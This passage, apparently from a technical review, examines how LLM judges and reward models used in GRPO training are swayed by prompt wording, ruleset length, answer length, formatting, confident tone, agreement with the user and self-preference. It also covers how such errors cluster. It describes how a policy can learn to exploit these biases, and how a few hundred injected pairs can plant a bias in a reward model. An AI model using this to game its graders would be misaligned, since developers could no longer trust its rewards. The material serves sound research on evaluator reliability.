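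The five-point scale explains much of the result for coherence. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings moved by one point, but GRPO can turn a one-point difference into a full-sized update when the other answers in the group are tied.

DeepSeek V4 Pro seems to be almost unaffected by wording, since rewording cost it only about two points beyond chance. But its verdicts already changed so often on identical prompts that the test could hardly detect an effect. Suppose a judge gives verdict *k* with probability *p*ₖ under one wording and *q*ₖ under the other. Two runs of the same prompt agree with probability Σ*p*ₖ² or Σ*q*ₖ², and two runs with different wordings agree with probability Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ. The measured effect of rewording is therefore

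Σ*p*ₖ*q*ₖ − ½(Σ*p*ₖ² + Σ*q*ₖ²) = −½ Σ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)².

Agreement falls by the square of the shift in the chance of a yes, so moderate shifts look small. If rewording lowers that chance from 0.6 to 0.4, the average reward falls by 0.2, but agreement falls by only 0.04. At temperature zero, the same judge would always give its more probable verdict, so the rewording would switch it from always yes to always no. Setting the temperature to zero to make a judge repeatable therefore also makes it more sensitive to wording on borderline answers.

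The study includes no OpenAI model, and no independent person or model checked that the paired instructions ask for the same judgment. An earlier version, which the researchers withdrew, had such a mismatch between instructions. One template reversed the accuracy question, so a judge could be right both times and still count as inconsistent.

Subasic and colleagues found a larger effect with five wordings, five judge models and 12 datasets. Average kappa was 0.89 for identical prompts and 0.40 across wordings, according to their results table, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 0.24. For ten human annotators who used the same reworded instructions, it was 0.80. The wording also changed which of four models was judged to give the most correct answers on a question-answering dataset, with GPT-4o ranking anywhere from first to third. But no wording was clearly better than the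 others. On three datasets with human ratings, the original prompt's correlation with those ratings was within 0.02 of the best wording's.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* used 20 trials per prompt, which makes it easier to tell a changed preference from chance. It tested two judges on ten questions, and a second prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. But the second prompt also asked the judge to work step by step, so it was more than a rewording.

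### A rule alone and in a ruleset

Instructions can also change a verdict even when the rule that decides it stays the same. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton compared a judge's verdict on a rule given alone with its verdict when the same rule was part of a longer list. They tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In one part of the study, the judge had to give a verdict on every rule before giving one for the whole list, so the researchers could see whether its verdict on a particular rule had changed.

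In one example, a user asks whether a 10-year-old can safely take melatonin to sleep. The response says melatonin is generally safe, suggests trying it for a few weeks and doesn't mention a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the response broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule. When it was given the rule as part of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document on how models should behave, it judged that the response broke no rules.

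Liao and colleagues report that in nearly all such inconsistencies, the judge was more lenient when the rule was part of a list. Inconsistency also increased with the length of the list in every model they tested. A policy trained on the whole list could therefore miss feedback on some rules. For example, if half the answers in a group recommend melatonin without mentioning a doctor, a judge that sees only the relevant rule may reject those answers, and training then discourages them. But if the judge sees the whole list and passes every answer, the group produces no update.

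The comparison doesn't show which verdict is right. A judge might overlook a rule in a long list, but it might also wrongly find a violation when asked about only one rule. Separate checks also give more chances for a false alarm. If each of 20 checks wrongly finds a violation 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, about a third of harmless answers will fail at least one.

### What a fixed prompt does to training

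Averaging repeated calls to the judge with the same wording reduces chance errors but not errors due to wording. Suppose that on a five-point scale, the wording shifts each answer's score by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.4, and chance adds an error with the same standard deviation to every call. The combined error of one call then has a standard deviation of 0.57. Averaging five calls with the same wording reduces this to 0.44, and even a hundred calls would leave 0.40. Averaging five calls with five different wordings reduces it to 0.25, provided the wordings' errors are independent. Neither method removes errors that the judge makes under every wording.

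Some errors caused by wording affect only a single answer, perhaps because an unusual phrase in it interacts with a word in the instructions. These errors may average out over a training run, since the policy writes thousands of different answers and can't learn anything general from such isolated errors. But if the wording biases the judge towards a feature that many answers share, that bias recurs in every batch and the policy can learn to produce the feature.

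Suppose one wording leads the judge to add 0.1 points to answers with a bulleted summary, while another leads it to subtract 0.1. In a group of eight equally good answers, four of which have such a summary, those four get an advantage of +1 under the first wording and −1 under the second. Training with the first wording would therefore push the policy toward bulleted summaries as strongly as training with the second would push it away from them. Developers comparing the finished policies might mistakenly attribute the difference to the training data or the random seed.

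Wording that makes the judge stricter can change what the model learns, even if the judge still ranks the answers in the same order. GRPO cancels a constant shift in graded scores, but with a yes-or-no judge, stricter wording changes which answers pass. If a strict wording passes only the best of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so the model mainly learns to imitate its best answers. If a lenient wording fails only the worst, that answer gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38, so the model mainly learns to avoid its worst answers.

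The rates in *JudgeSense* suggest that changed verdicts would affect many groups. If rewording the instructions had an independent 4.4% chance of changing each of Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy verdicts, at least one verdict would change in 30% of groups of eight. At the model's rate for coherence ratings, at least one would change in 85% of groups. Real changes probably cluster on borderline answers, so they may affect fewer groups but change more verdicts in each affected group.

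None of these rewording studies trained two policies with judge prompts that differed only in wording, so we don't know how much the resulting policies would differ. The similar correlations with human ratings in the study by Subasic and colleagues give some reason to expect policies of about equal quality. But that evidence comes from fixed sets of answers, and a policy in training may find whatever a particular wording leads the judge to overvalue. Experiments with random noise don't settle the question either. Plesner and colleagues draw new errors each time the policy encounters a prompt, and they point out that this doesn't model a verifier's persistent blind spots.

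### Using several wordings

The most direct remedy is to judge each answer under several wordings and average the scores. Subasic and colleagues tested this on three datasets. Scores from the original prompt correlated with human ratings at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49, and averaging five wordings raised the correlations to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. Keeping only verdicts reached under more than half of the wordings raised them further, to 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55. But that method leaves out the answers on which the wordings disagree, which are probably the hardest to judge, and a training program still has to handle them.

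Some of the gain may come from judging each answer five times rather than from varying the wording. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare five wordings with five samples from one prompt. Changing the order of the score options helped far more than repeating the same order. The same may be true of changing the wording, but no one has yet shown this.

Using five wordings also takes five times as many judge calls. To reduce the number of calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority, and report an average of 1.99 calls per answer. They calculated this average as if a single verdict would be enough for every answer, so it includes extra calls only for the classifier's false alarms. On graded scales, the first verdict matched the majority only 44% of the time, and accounting for this makes the average closer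 to three calls. The classifier might also become less reliable as the policy's answers change.

An option that requires fewer calls would be to keep one call per answer but draw a new wording for each group. No single wording's bias would then persist throughout the run, and all the answers in a group would still be judged under the same instructions. As with the order of the answers, a separate draw for each answer could reverse their ranking. None of these studies tested either scheme in training.

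### Changing the rules or the judge

Checking one criterion per call keeps the other criteria, and the criterion's position in the list, from affecting the verdict. But long rubrics then require many more calls. With 16 answers per prompt and the 7 to 20 criteria that Gunjal and colleagues used, each prompt would need 112 to 320 calls instead of 16. People seem to find separate criteria easier too, since three of the nine practitioners in the study by Shankar and colleagues had trouble keeping all their criteria in mind and wanted to grade them one by one. The Princeton results support using separate calls to avoid the leniency that comes with long lists, but they don't establish that the separate verdicts are more accurate.

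Clearer rules can help without extra calls to the judge. When Liao and colleagues used an automated process to rewrite ambiguous rules, the judges became more consistent. Rules don't have to be longer to be clearer, and extra detail can hurt. In trivia tests by Thakur and colleagues, weaker judges did worse with detailed guidelines.

Asking the judge to reason in a prescribed structure did not reliably help in the Princeton study. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, 2026), which tests judges on instructions with several constraints, similarly found that reasoning made verdicts more accurate but not always more stable. The most accurate judges weren't always the most consistent.

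Liao and colleagues also used GRPO to train a judge to make its verdicts on single rules agree with its verdicts on whole rulesets, and its consistency improved. Accuracy has to be checked separately after this kind of training, as it does after training for consistency across answer orders. To detect prompt sensitivity, a developer can rerun the original prompt and a reworded one on a sample of the policy's answers. The test should use the same software as in training, because software can also affect consistency. When Bellibatlu and colleagues moved Claude Haiku 4.5 from direct calls to an agent program that sent items in batches, the model's agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%.

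## Which features of an answer earn credit they do not deserve?

The developer chooses the order of the answers and the wording of the judge's instructions, but the policy writes the answers. If a judge gives extra credit for length, formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user or prose like its own, training can teach the policy to write answers with these features. Some of that credit may be deserved, since an answer can be longer for a good reason.

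### Separating a bias from a fair preference

In public datasets of ranked answers, the preferred ones tend to be longer and contain more lists. Those answers may also be better, so this pattern alone doesn't reveal a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) therefore removed only one kind of formatting from each answer and had judges compare the versions with and without it. A judge that scores only content should choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87% and the one with lists 76%.

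Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, set a harder test using pairs of answers that people had ranked. A model rewrote both answers in each pair, removing a feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one while changing as little else as possible. The researchers then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. Leaving out pairs that the judge got wrong before the rewrite, for example because it accepted 7 as the square root of 36, helps to separate bias from ignorance.

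The table covers 7 of the 18 judges and gives the share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. Prometheus is a model tuned for judging, Skywork is a reward model, and the others are general models prompted to judge.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 9.2% |
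| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 26.9% |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 45.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 12.5% | 22.2% | 7.0% | 10.5% |

These rates may be too low. Rewriting an answer can accidentally change its content, so the researchers kept only the rewritten pairs for which Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer. For length, 291 of 500 pairs remained. This filter would also have removed pairs in which the added feature misled Gemini, leaving an easier test.

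Pairs with the same content show which version a judge prefers when the answers are otherwise equal, which is often nearly true within a GRPO group. Zhou and colleagues' pairs instead show how often a feature outweighs a real difference in quality.

### Length

Judges don't all prefer longer answers. Soumik (2026), in a third paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was mostly a padded version of the other. The short answers averaged 64 words and the padded ones 178. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Claude's score is weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers, since it comes from a net difference of six pairs.

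Soumik also tested whether the judges could recognise an answer that was longer because it was more complete. He cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges chose the full version 88% to 100% of the time. So they could recognise completeness, but some of them also rewarded padding.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the same split among five reward models. On school mathematics questions, they compared a wrong answer first with a correct one of similar length, then with a wordier version of the correct one. An older model was no better than chance on the first comparison but usually chose correctly on the second, apparently because the correct answer was now longer. Several newer models did worse on the second comparison. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.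 Some of the penalty for length may have been fair, though, because the small model that wrote the longer versions could have introduced mistakes.

A developer therefore can't correct for length with a standard penalty. Penalising long answers would help with Llama 3.3 70B, but it would increase the bias of a judge that already favours short ones.

### Formatting

Soumik used the same kind of score for Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. The judges compared formatted answers with plain prose with the same content, in both orders. The table's last two columns show how often each judge agreed with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs, first with a minimal prompt and then with the combined method described below.

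| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter | Agreement, minimal prompt | Agreement, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, far below formatting bias, but the two scores aren't quite comparable. The test for position bias used two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie, while the test pairs for formatting made a tie harder to call. Order clearly mattered more on the MT-Bench pairs than on the identical answers. When Soumik ran each MT-Bench comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed, GPT-4o's ties rose from 14 to 83.

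Formatting can also make an answer easier to read, so Soumik checked whether people shared the judges' preference for Markdown. He and a volunteer each compared 30 pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With so few verdicts, the gap between 57% and 73% could be chance, but the gap between 57% and 97% is unlikely to be. The judges' preference was strongest for technical questions and weakest for creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored +1.00 on mathematics and 0.00 on creative writing. Lists and headings probably help more in a technical answer, so some of this preference may be reasonable.

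### Confident tone and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of expressed confidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models preferred the one without the hedge. When only the correct answer had the hedge, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to sound certain even when it is guessing. For example, if all eight answers in a group are wrong and four are hedged, a judge with this preference will give the other four higher rewards.

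To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, the researchers took questions on which a model had already ranked the correct answer highest and added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth.

Not all of these changes are sycophancy, because extra text can disrupt a weak model's ranking regardless of what the text says. The older model had answered all these questions correctly without the user's suggestion. With the suggestion, it preferred the user's answer 63% of the time when that answer was wrong and only 60% when it was right, which looks more like confusion than sycophancy. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the figures were 58% and 99.6%, which is much better evidence that the model was following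 the user.

### Resemblance to the judge's own writing

A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to rule this out in a study of 20 models. Each model answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

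Each of the 20 models then acted as a judge. It first had to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality, because a judge that chooses at random would otherwise look unbiased. The researchers then measured how often it chose its own answer over an equally good one, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that didn't include its answers. The baseline is meant to remove the effects of position and general style preferences. The difference is the self-preference score, which can be negative if a judge disfavours its own answers.

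Yang and colleagues report that more capable models were not reliably less biased and were sometimes more biased. Scoring the answers on separate dimensions instead of giving one overall verdict reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Both results depend on the paired answers being equal in quality, which is doubtful for some pairs. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average over the same answer, more than twice the allowed gap. Three human experts who grouped similar answers by quality agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable, since the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases for this check, but many pairs may still have had a better answer.

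Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce judges' preference for their own answers by disguising who had written them. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced this self-preference, but paraphrasing more thoroughly could reverse the effect. The judges therefore seem to respond to more than the choice of a few words.

For GRPO, a judge that favours its own model's answers may do less harm than these studies suggest. All the answers in a group come from the same policy, and a bonus that they share equally cancels out. The bias does harm when some answers in the group resemble the judge's writing more than others. Fein and colleagues measured something close to this by calculating how probable a text was under each of ten language models compared with the others, and correlating this with the rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1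 in absolute value, though for individual models they reached 0.2 to 0.4. Even a weak preference could change the policy's style over many updates, but Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy to test this.

### Judges that reason first

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 judges with and without written reasoning before the verdict. The researchers had another model lengthen the worse answer in each pair and measured how consistent the judge's verdicts remained. For the 4B model, reasoning raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5%. On the harder chat questions it rose from 59.5% to 71.9%, so reasoning reduced the inconsistency but left much of it.

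Reasoning may have helped by making differences in quality clearer, without weakening the bias. In the simple model used for answer order, the bias is less likely to change a verdict if the quality difference *q* grows or the bias *b* shrinks. The 4B model's accuracy on the harder chat questions did rise, from 60% to 79%. If a larger *q* is the whole explanation, reasoning won't help when the answers are equally good.

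Soumik's padded pairs partly test this, and asking the judges to work step by step did not reduce their preference for length. GPT-4o's preference rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at +0.40. The same prompt did reduce the preference for Markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues also found reasoning models less biased in general, but length changed 30.5% of the correct verdicts by o4-mini and only 13.0% of those by Kimi K2 Instruct, which doesn't reason first.

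### Higher agreement without less bias

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a minimal baseline prompt, single remedies (such as rubrics, repeated votes and panels of different judges) and combinations of remedies. The combined method in the table above uses a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, runs each comparison in both orders, and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. It raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Agreement hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

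Under the combined method, Claude agreed with people more often on ordinary answers but was no harder to exploit through formatting or padding. Its length score went from −0.12 to +0.14, and its Markdown score rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, so the gain in agreement did not come from reducing its preference for formatting.

The method did worse on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy there fell from 66.5% to 53.5%, partly because the tie rule discards correct verdicts. Step-by-step reasoning alone did better, raising Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. A policy that has learned to exploit its judge will produce answers more like LLMBar's than MT-Bench's, so a developer choosing a judge for training should probably give the LLMBar results more weight.

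### Correcting the judge itself

Fein and colleagues removed some biases from reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns a text into a list of numbers, the hidden state *h*, and calculates the reward from it. The researchers averaged the hidden states of wordy correct answers and of concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, as the direction *p* that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from every hidden state:

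*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*.

If the reward is a weighted sum *w* · *h*, the correction subtracts (*p* · *h*)(*w* · *p*) from it, where *p* is the wordiness direction. The correction is large when the text is far along that direction and the reward depends heavily on it.

The correction worked well for length. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question and let the reward model choose one. The average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute value, and the share of chosen answers that were correct rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and the effect of answer position in three.

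The method failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other damage. The direction that represents agreement apparently also carries information the model needs. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a developer can't use it on a judge available only through a company's interface.

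Zhou and colleagues instead trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer had the misleading feature. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the share of correct verdicts that became wrong from 26.9% to 10.8%. Training without such pairs reduced it only to 20.7%. But the trained judge was right on 77.4% of the pairs with added features and only 72.1% of the original pairs. It may have learned that answers with these features are usually worse, which was always true in its training pairs. A policy could exploit that bias too, for example by avoiding useful lists.

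### From a few hundred pairs to a trained policy

A reward model can learn a bias from very little training data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed all pairs containing bold text or lists from a dataset of ranked answers and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list, equal to 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs. The preference for lists rose to 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs with bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

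On the same tests, GPT-4 Turbo preferred lists 76% of the time and bold text 89.5% of the time. A developer using it as a judge would therefore start with biases about as strong as those the researchers injected.

Policies trained with a reward model that had received both kinds of pairs, 2.1% of the data in total, used more bold text and lists than before. The increase was larger when the reward model kept scoring the policy's latest answers, as in GRPO, than when it scored one fixed batch. With new answers each round, 20,000 training pairs produced about as much bias as 60,000 from a fixed batch, and further rounds increased it. In a separate experiment that started from a different model, even the reward model without injected pairs increased the use of both formats, so deleting the biased examples had not been enough to prevent the increase.

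Deleting them also removed 57% of the pairs in one version of the dataset and made the reward model less accurate. A better approach was to train the reward model to give two scores, one that correlates with formatting and one that doesn't. This reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on other tests stayed about the same.

### Why these biases matter more in training

If a judge always favours the answer shown first and the order is random, its errors teach the policy almost nothing about lists. Over 1,000 comparisons between an answer with a list and one without, the answer with the list comes first about 500 times, give or take 16, so the errors roughly cancel. If the judge favours lists instead, the error helps the answer with the list all 1,000 times. The wording of the judge's instructions does similar harm mainly when it makes the judge favour a feature of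 the answer, such as a list.

Ordinary models already write lists, hedge on some answers and agree with some users, so training only has to change how often the policy does these things.

Even a sensible preference can become a bias during training. Suppose 60% of a policy's good answers contain a list, but only 40% of its bad ones do. A judge that treats a list as weak evidence of quality will be right more often than wrong. But adding a list is easier than improving an answer, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues point out, so training may teach the policy to add lists to good and bad answers alike. Lists would then no longer be evidence of quality, but the judge would still mark down good answers without them.

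## Why do a judge's errors cluster instead of spreading evenly?

A judge's error rates depend on how hard the prompt is, which model wrote the answer, and whether the answer has features the judge favors, such as lists. Different judges also tend to make errors in the same cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest model of an unreliable judge, which treats errors as random, with one fixed rate of false positives and one of false negatives. If judges worked like this, a developer could measure both rates and correct the updates for them.

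### Hard problems and convincing mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that had no reference answer on 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Fifteen models answered every question 64 times. Each model then judged a sample of answers from all fifteen, explaining its reasoning before marking each one correct or incorrect. The researchers rated a question's difficulty by how often the fifteen models solved it.

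The judges rejected a larger share of right answers as the questions got harder. Gupta and Joshi report false-negative rates of 0.6% for the easiest quarter of the questions and 49.0% for the hardest. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often the judges caught wrong answers.

Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their result with the answer they were judging. On hard problems their own solutions were more often wrong, so they rejected correct answers. Zhou and colleagues had another model check GPT-4o's explanations, and it found this kind of mistake in 39.1% of the false negatives on hard problems. The remaining false negatives have no identified cause.

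A judge that works this way can do worse than chance on some prompts. Suppose a question has three options, the right answer is A, and the judge wrongly picks B. It then rejects every answer of A. If the policy's wrong answers are split evenly between B and C, the judge accepts half of them. Youden's J is then 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so wrong answers earn more reward on average than right ones. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why judges did worse than chance on hard logic questions. A judge could have a high J over a whole dataset and still train the policy in the wrong direction on the hardest prompts.

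In the same study, Qwen2.5-72B judged answers to mathematics problems. It correctly rejected 0.68 of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.17 of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong answer, so a difference in the problems doesn't explain the gap. Weak models contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or never reach an answer. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason coherently to a wrong result. The researchers used a model to look for surface errors in nearly 99,000 wrong answers, and it found them less often as the models that wrote the answers improved.

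J cannot exceed the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, so it was at most 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's answers, however well the judge recognised right answers.

A stronger judge helps less than one might expect. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) levelled off at around 0.65, even for the best problem solvers. For filtering answers from strong models, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B. Current judges would surely do better on these problems, but they also have to grade policies that make subtler mistakes.

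### Criteria that judges dispute

Judges are similarly uneven when they check one criterion at a time. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had four judges mark answers against criteria that people had written or checked, and discarded the cases on which all four agreed. The judges then reconsidered each remaining criterion separately, and the 2,034 cases on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 cases on which those two models agreed became the hard set.

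The table gives balanced accuracy, for which 50% is chance, and the corresponding J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set | J, easy | J, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% | | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% | | 0.66 |
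| o3 | not tested | 84.8% | | 0.70 |

The top score is probably too high, because o3 helped set the labels. People who checked 160 of the cases agreed with the labels 85% of the time, so differences between judges that score near 85% may not mean much. The low scores are low partly because the hard set contains only cases on which good judges had already disagreed.

In training, though, the disputed cases often matter most. Once all of a policy's answers meet the easy criteria, those criteria no longer distinguish the answers in a group, and the update depends on the criteria that judges find hard. With GPT-4o as judge, the difference in reward between meeting and missing a disputed criterion would be about a sixth of the difference for an easy one. Answer order also does the most harm when the answers are close in quality.

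Accuracy also varied with the type of criterion, and different judges were weak on different types. GPT-4o was right on 79.0% of criteria about style and tone but only 61.3% of those about the order of items. gpt-oss-120b was right on 94.7% of the ordering criteria. A policy trained with GPT-4o as the judge would therefore get a more accurate signal about its tone than about its ordering.

### Why the rate moves during training

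A judge's error rate changes during training as the policy learns to solve harder prompts. For example, a training set might be half easy prompts and half hard ones, with false-negative rates of 0.6% and 49.0%, as in the easiest and hardest quarters above. If the policy solves 60% of the easy prompts and 2% of the hard ones early in training, nearly all its right answers are to easy prompts, and the judge rejects about 2% of all its right answers. If the policy later solves 95% of the easy prompts and 40% of the hard ones, the judge rejects about 15%, although neither the judge nor the prompts have changed.

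GRPO makes this problem worse because easy prompts contribute little to training. When the model answers a prompt correctly 95% of the time, all eight answers in a group are right about two times in three, and if the judge accepts them all, the group produces no update. Most of the remaining learning comes from hard prompts, where the judge rejects about half of the right answers.

Meanwhile, the policy's wrong answers probably become more convincing, which raises the false-positive rate. This can happen without reward hacking, because a policy that gets better at mathematics also makes mistakes that are harder to spot. The improvement within one run may be much smaller than the difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, but Gupta and Joshi cite one case from training in which a frozen reward model that graded reasoning steps lost accuracy as the run went on.

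### Errors shared by answers to one prompt

Uneven error rates also make errors come in batches. If a judge misunderstands a prompt that has eight answers, it may misjudge all of them, and the developer learns much less about the judge from those eight verdicts than from eight independent ones.

If each of *n* errors has variance *s*² and any two have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

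*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

With *r* = 0, this is *s*²/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With a positive *r*, the variance never falls below *rs*². Averaging *n* correlated errors reduces the variance as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) studied 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote to mathematics problems. The correlation between verifier errors in the same group was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56), so eight answers gave roughly as much information about errors as 1.7 independent ones. Survey statisticians call this second number the effective sample size.

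The verifiers in this study were rule-based programs that compare an answer with a key, so the figure doesn't apply directly to LLM judges. The paper also doesn't explain how it separated the verifiers' errors from the policy's, and the correlation doesn't use the human labels that the study collected for another purpose. If some of the policy's wrong answers were counted as verifier errors, the correlation would largely reflect which prompts the policy can solve.

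Xin acknowledges that even with a clean count, difficulty alone could produce much of the correlation. If half of the right answers were to the easiest questions and half to the hardest, and a judge erred independently on each at rates of 0.6% and 49.0% respectively, the errors on two answers to the same question would have a correlation of 0.31, only because the two answers share a difficulty. Xin doesn't try to separate the effect of difficulty from that of a shared answer format. Format may matter too, since the correlation was about 0.69 for answers with square roots, 0.47 for fractions and almost zero for answers with units.

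GRPO cancels an error that raises every reward in the group equally, but when a verifier gives only pass or fail, a shared error more often eliminates the group's update. For example, if the verifier can't parse fractions and all three correct answers in a group of eight are fractions, it rejects all eight and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

The damage is greater when only some of the answers share the cause of the error. If two of the three right answers are fractions and the third is a decimal, the program accepts only the decimal. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, while the two fractions get −0.38, the same as the wrong answers. The policy learns to write decimals, and every prompt where a fraction is possible reinforces the habit. The next section describes training runs in which researchers flipped a whole group's rewards together, but those runs cover only the milder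 case, where the error affects every answer in the group.

### Errors shared by criteria in one call

Rubrics average many small verdicts into one reward, which can protect against judge errors only to the extent that those errors are independent. If ten equally weighted criteria have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.3, averaging them reduces noise only as much as averaging 2.7 independent criteria would.

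Nobody seems to have measured this correlation, but there is evidence that criteria interfere with each other when a judge checks them in the same call. Pan and colleagues compared checking the whole list at once with checking each criterion separately, and had the judges explain their verdicts both times. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 70.4% with the whole list and 82.2% with separate calls, while Qwen2.5-32B's was 69.9% and 77.4%. They suggest that a long list overloads the judge and makes it overlook individual criteria. The lower accuracy could also arise if the judge forms an overall impression of the answer that influences every verdict, which would make the errors correlate.

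In the same study, three judges marked the same set of answers from Qwen2.5-7B. When the whole list went into one call with no explanation, GPT-4o gave the answers 80% of the available credit and GPT-5.1 gave them 55%. With separate calls and explanations, the judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%. If a judge's leniency changed from one call to the next, the answers in a group would be reordered.

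### Nine judges, two votes

An obvious way to correct one judge's mistakes is to take a majority vote of several judges. If nine judges err independently and each is right more often than not, the vote should be right far more often than any of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

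For each judge, Kohli listed which of the 1,000 items it got wrong, then calculated the correlation between these lists for all 36 pairs of judges. The average was 0.391. The formula for *n*_eff then gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, which the paper's title rounds to two. On RewardBench, where the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel had 1.99 effective votes.

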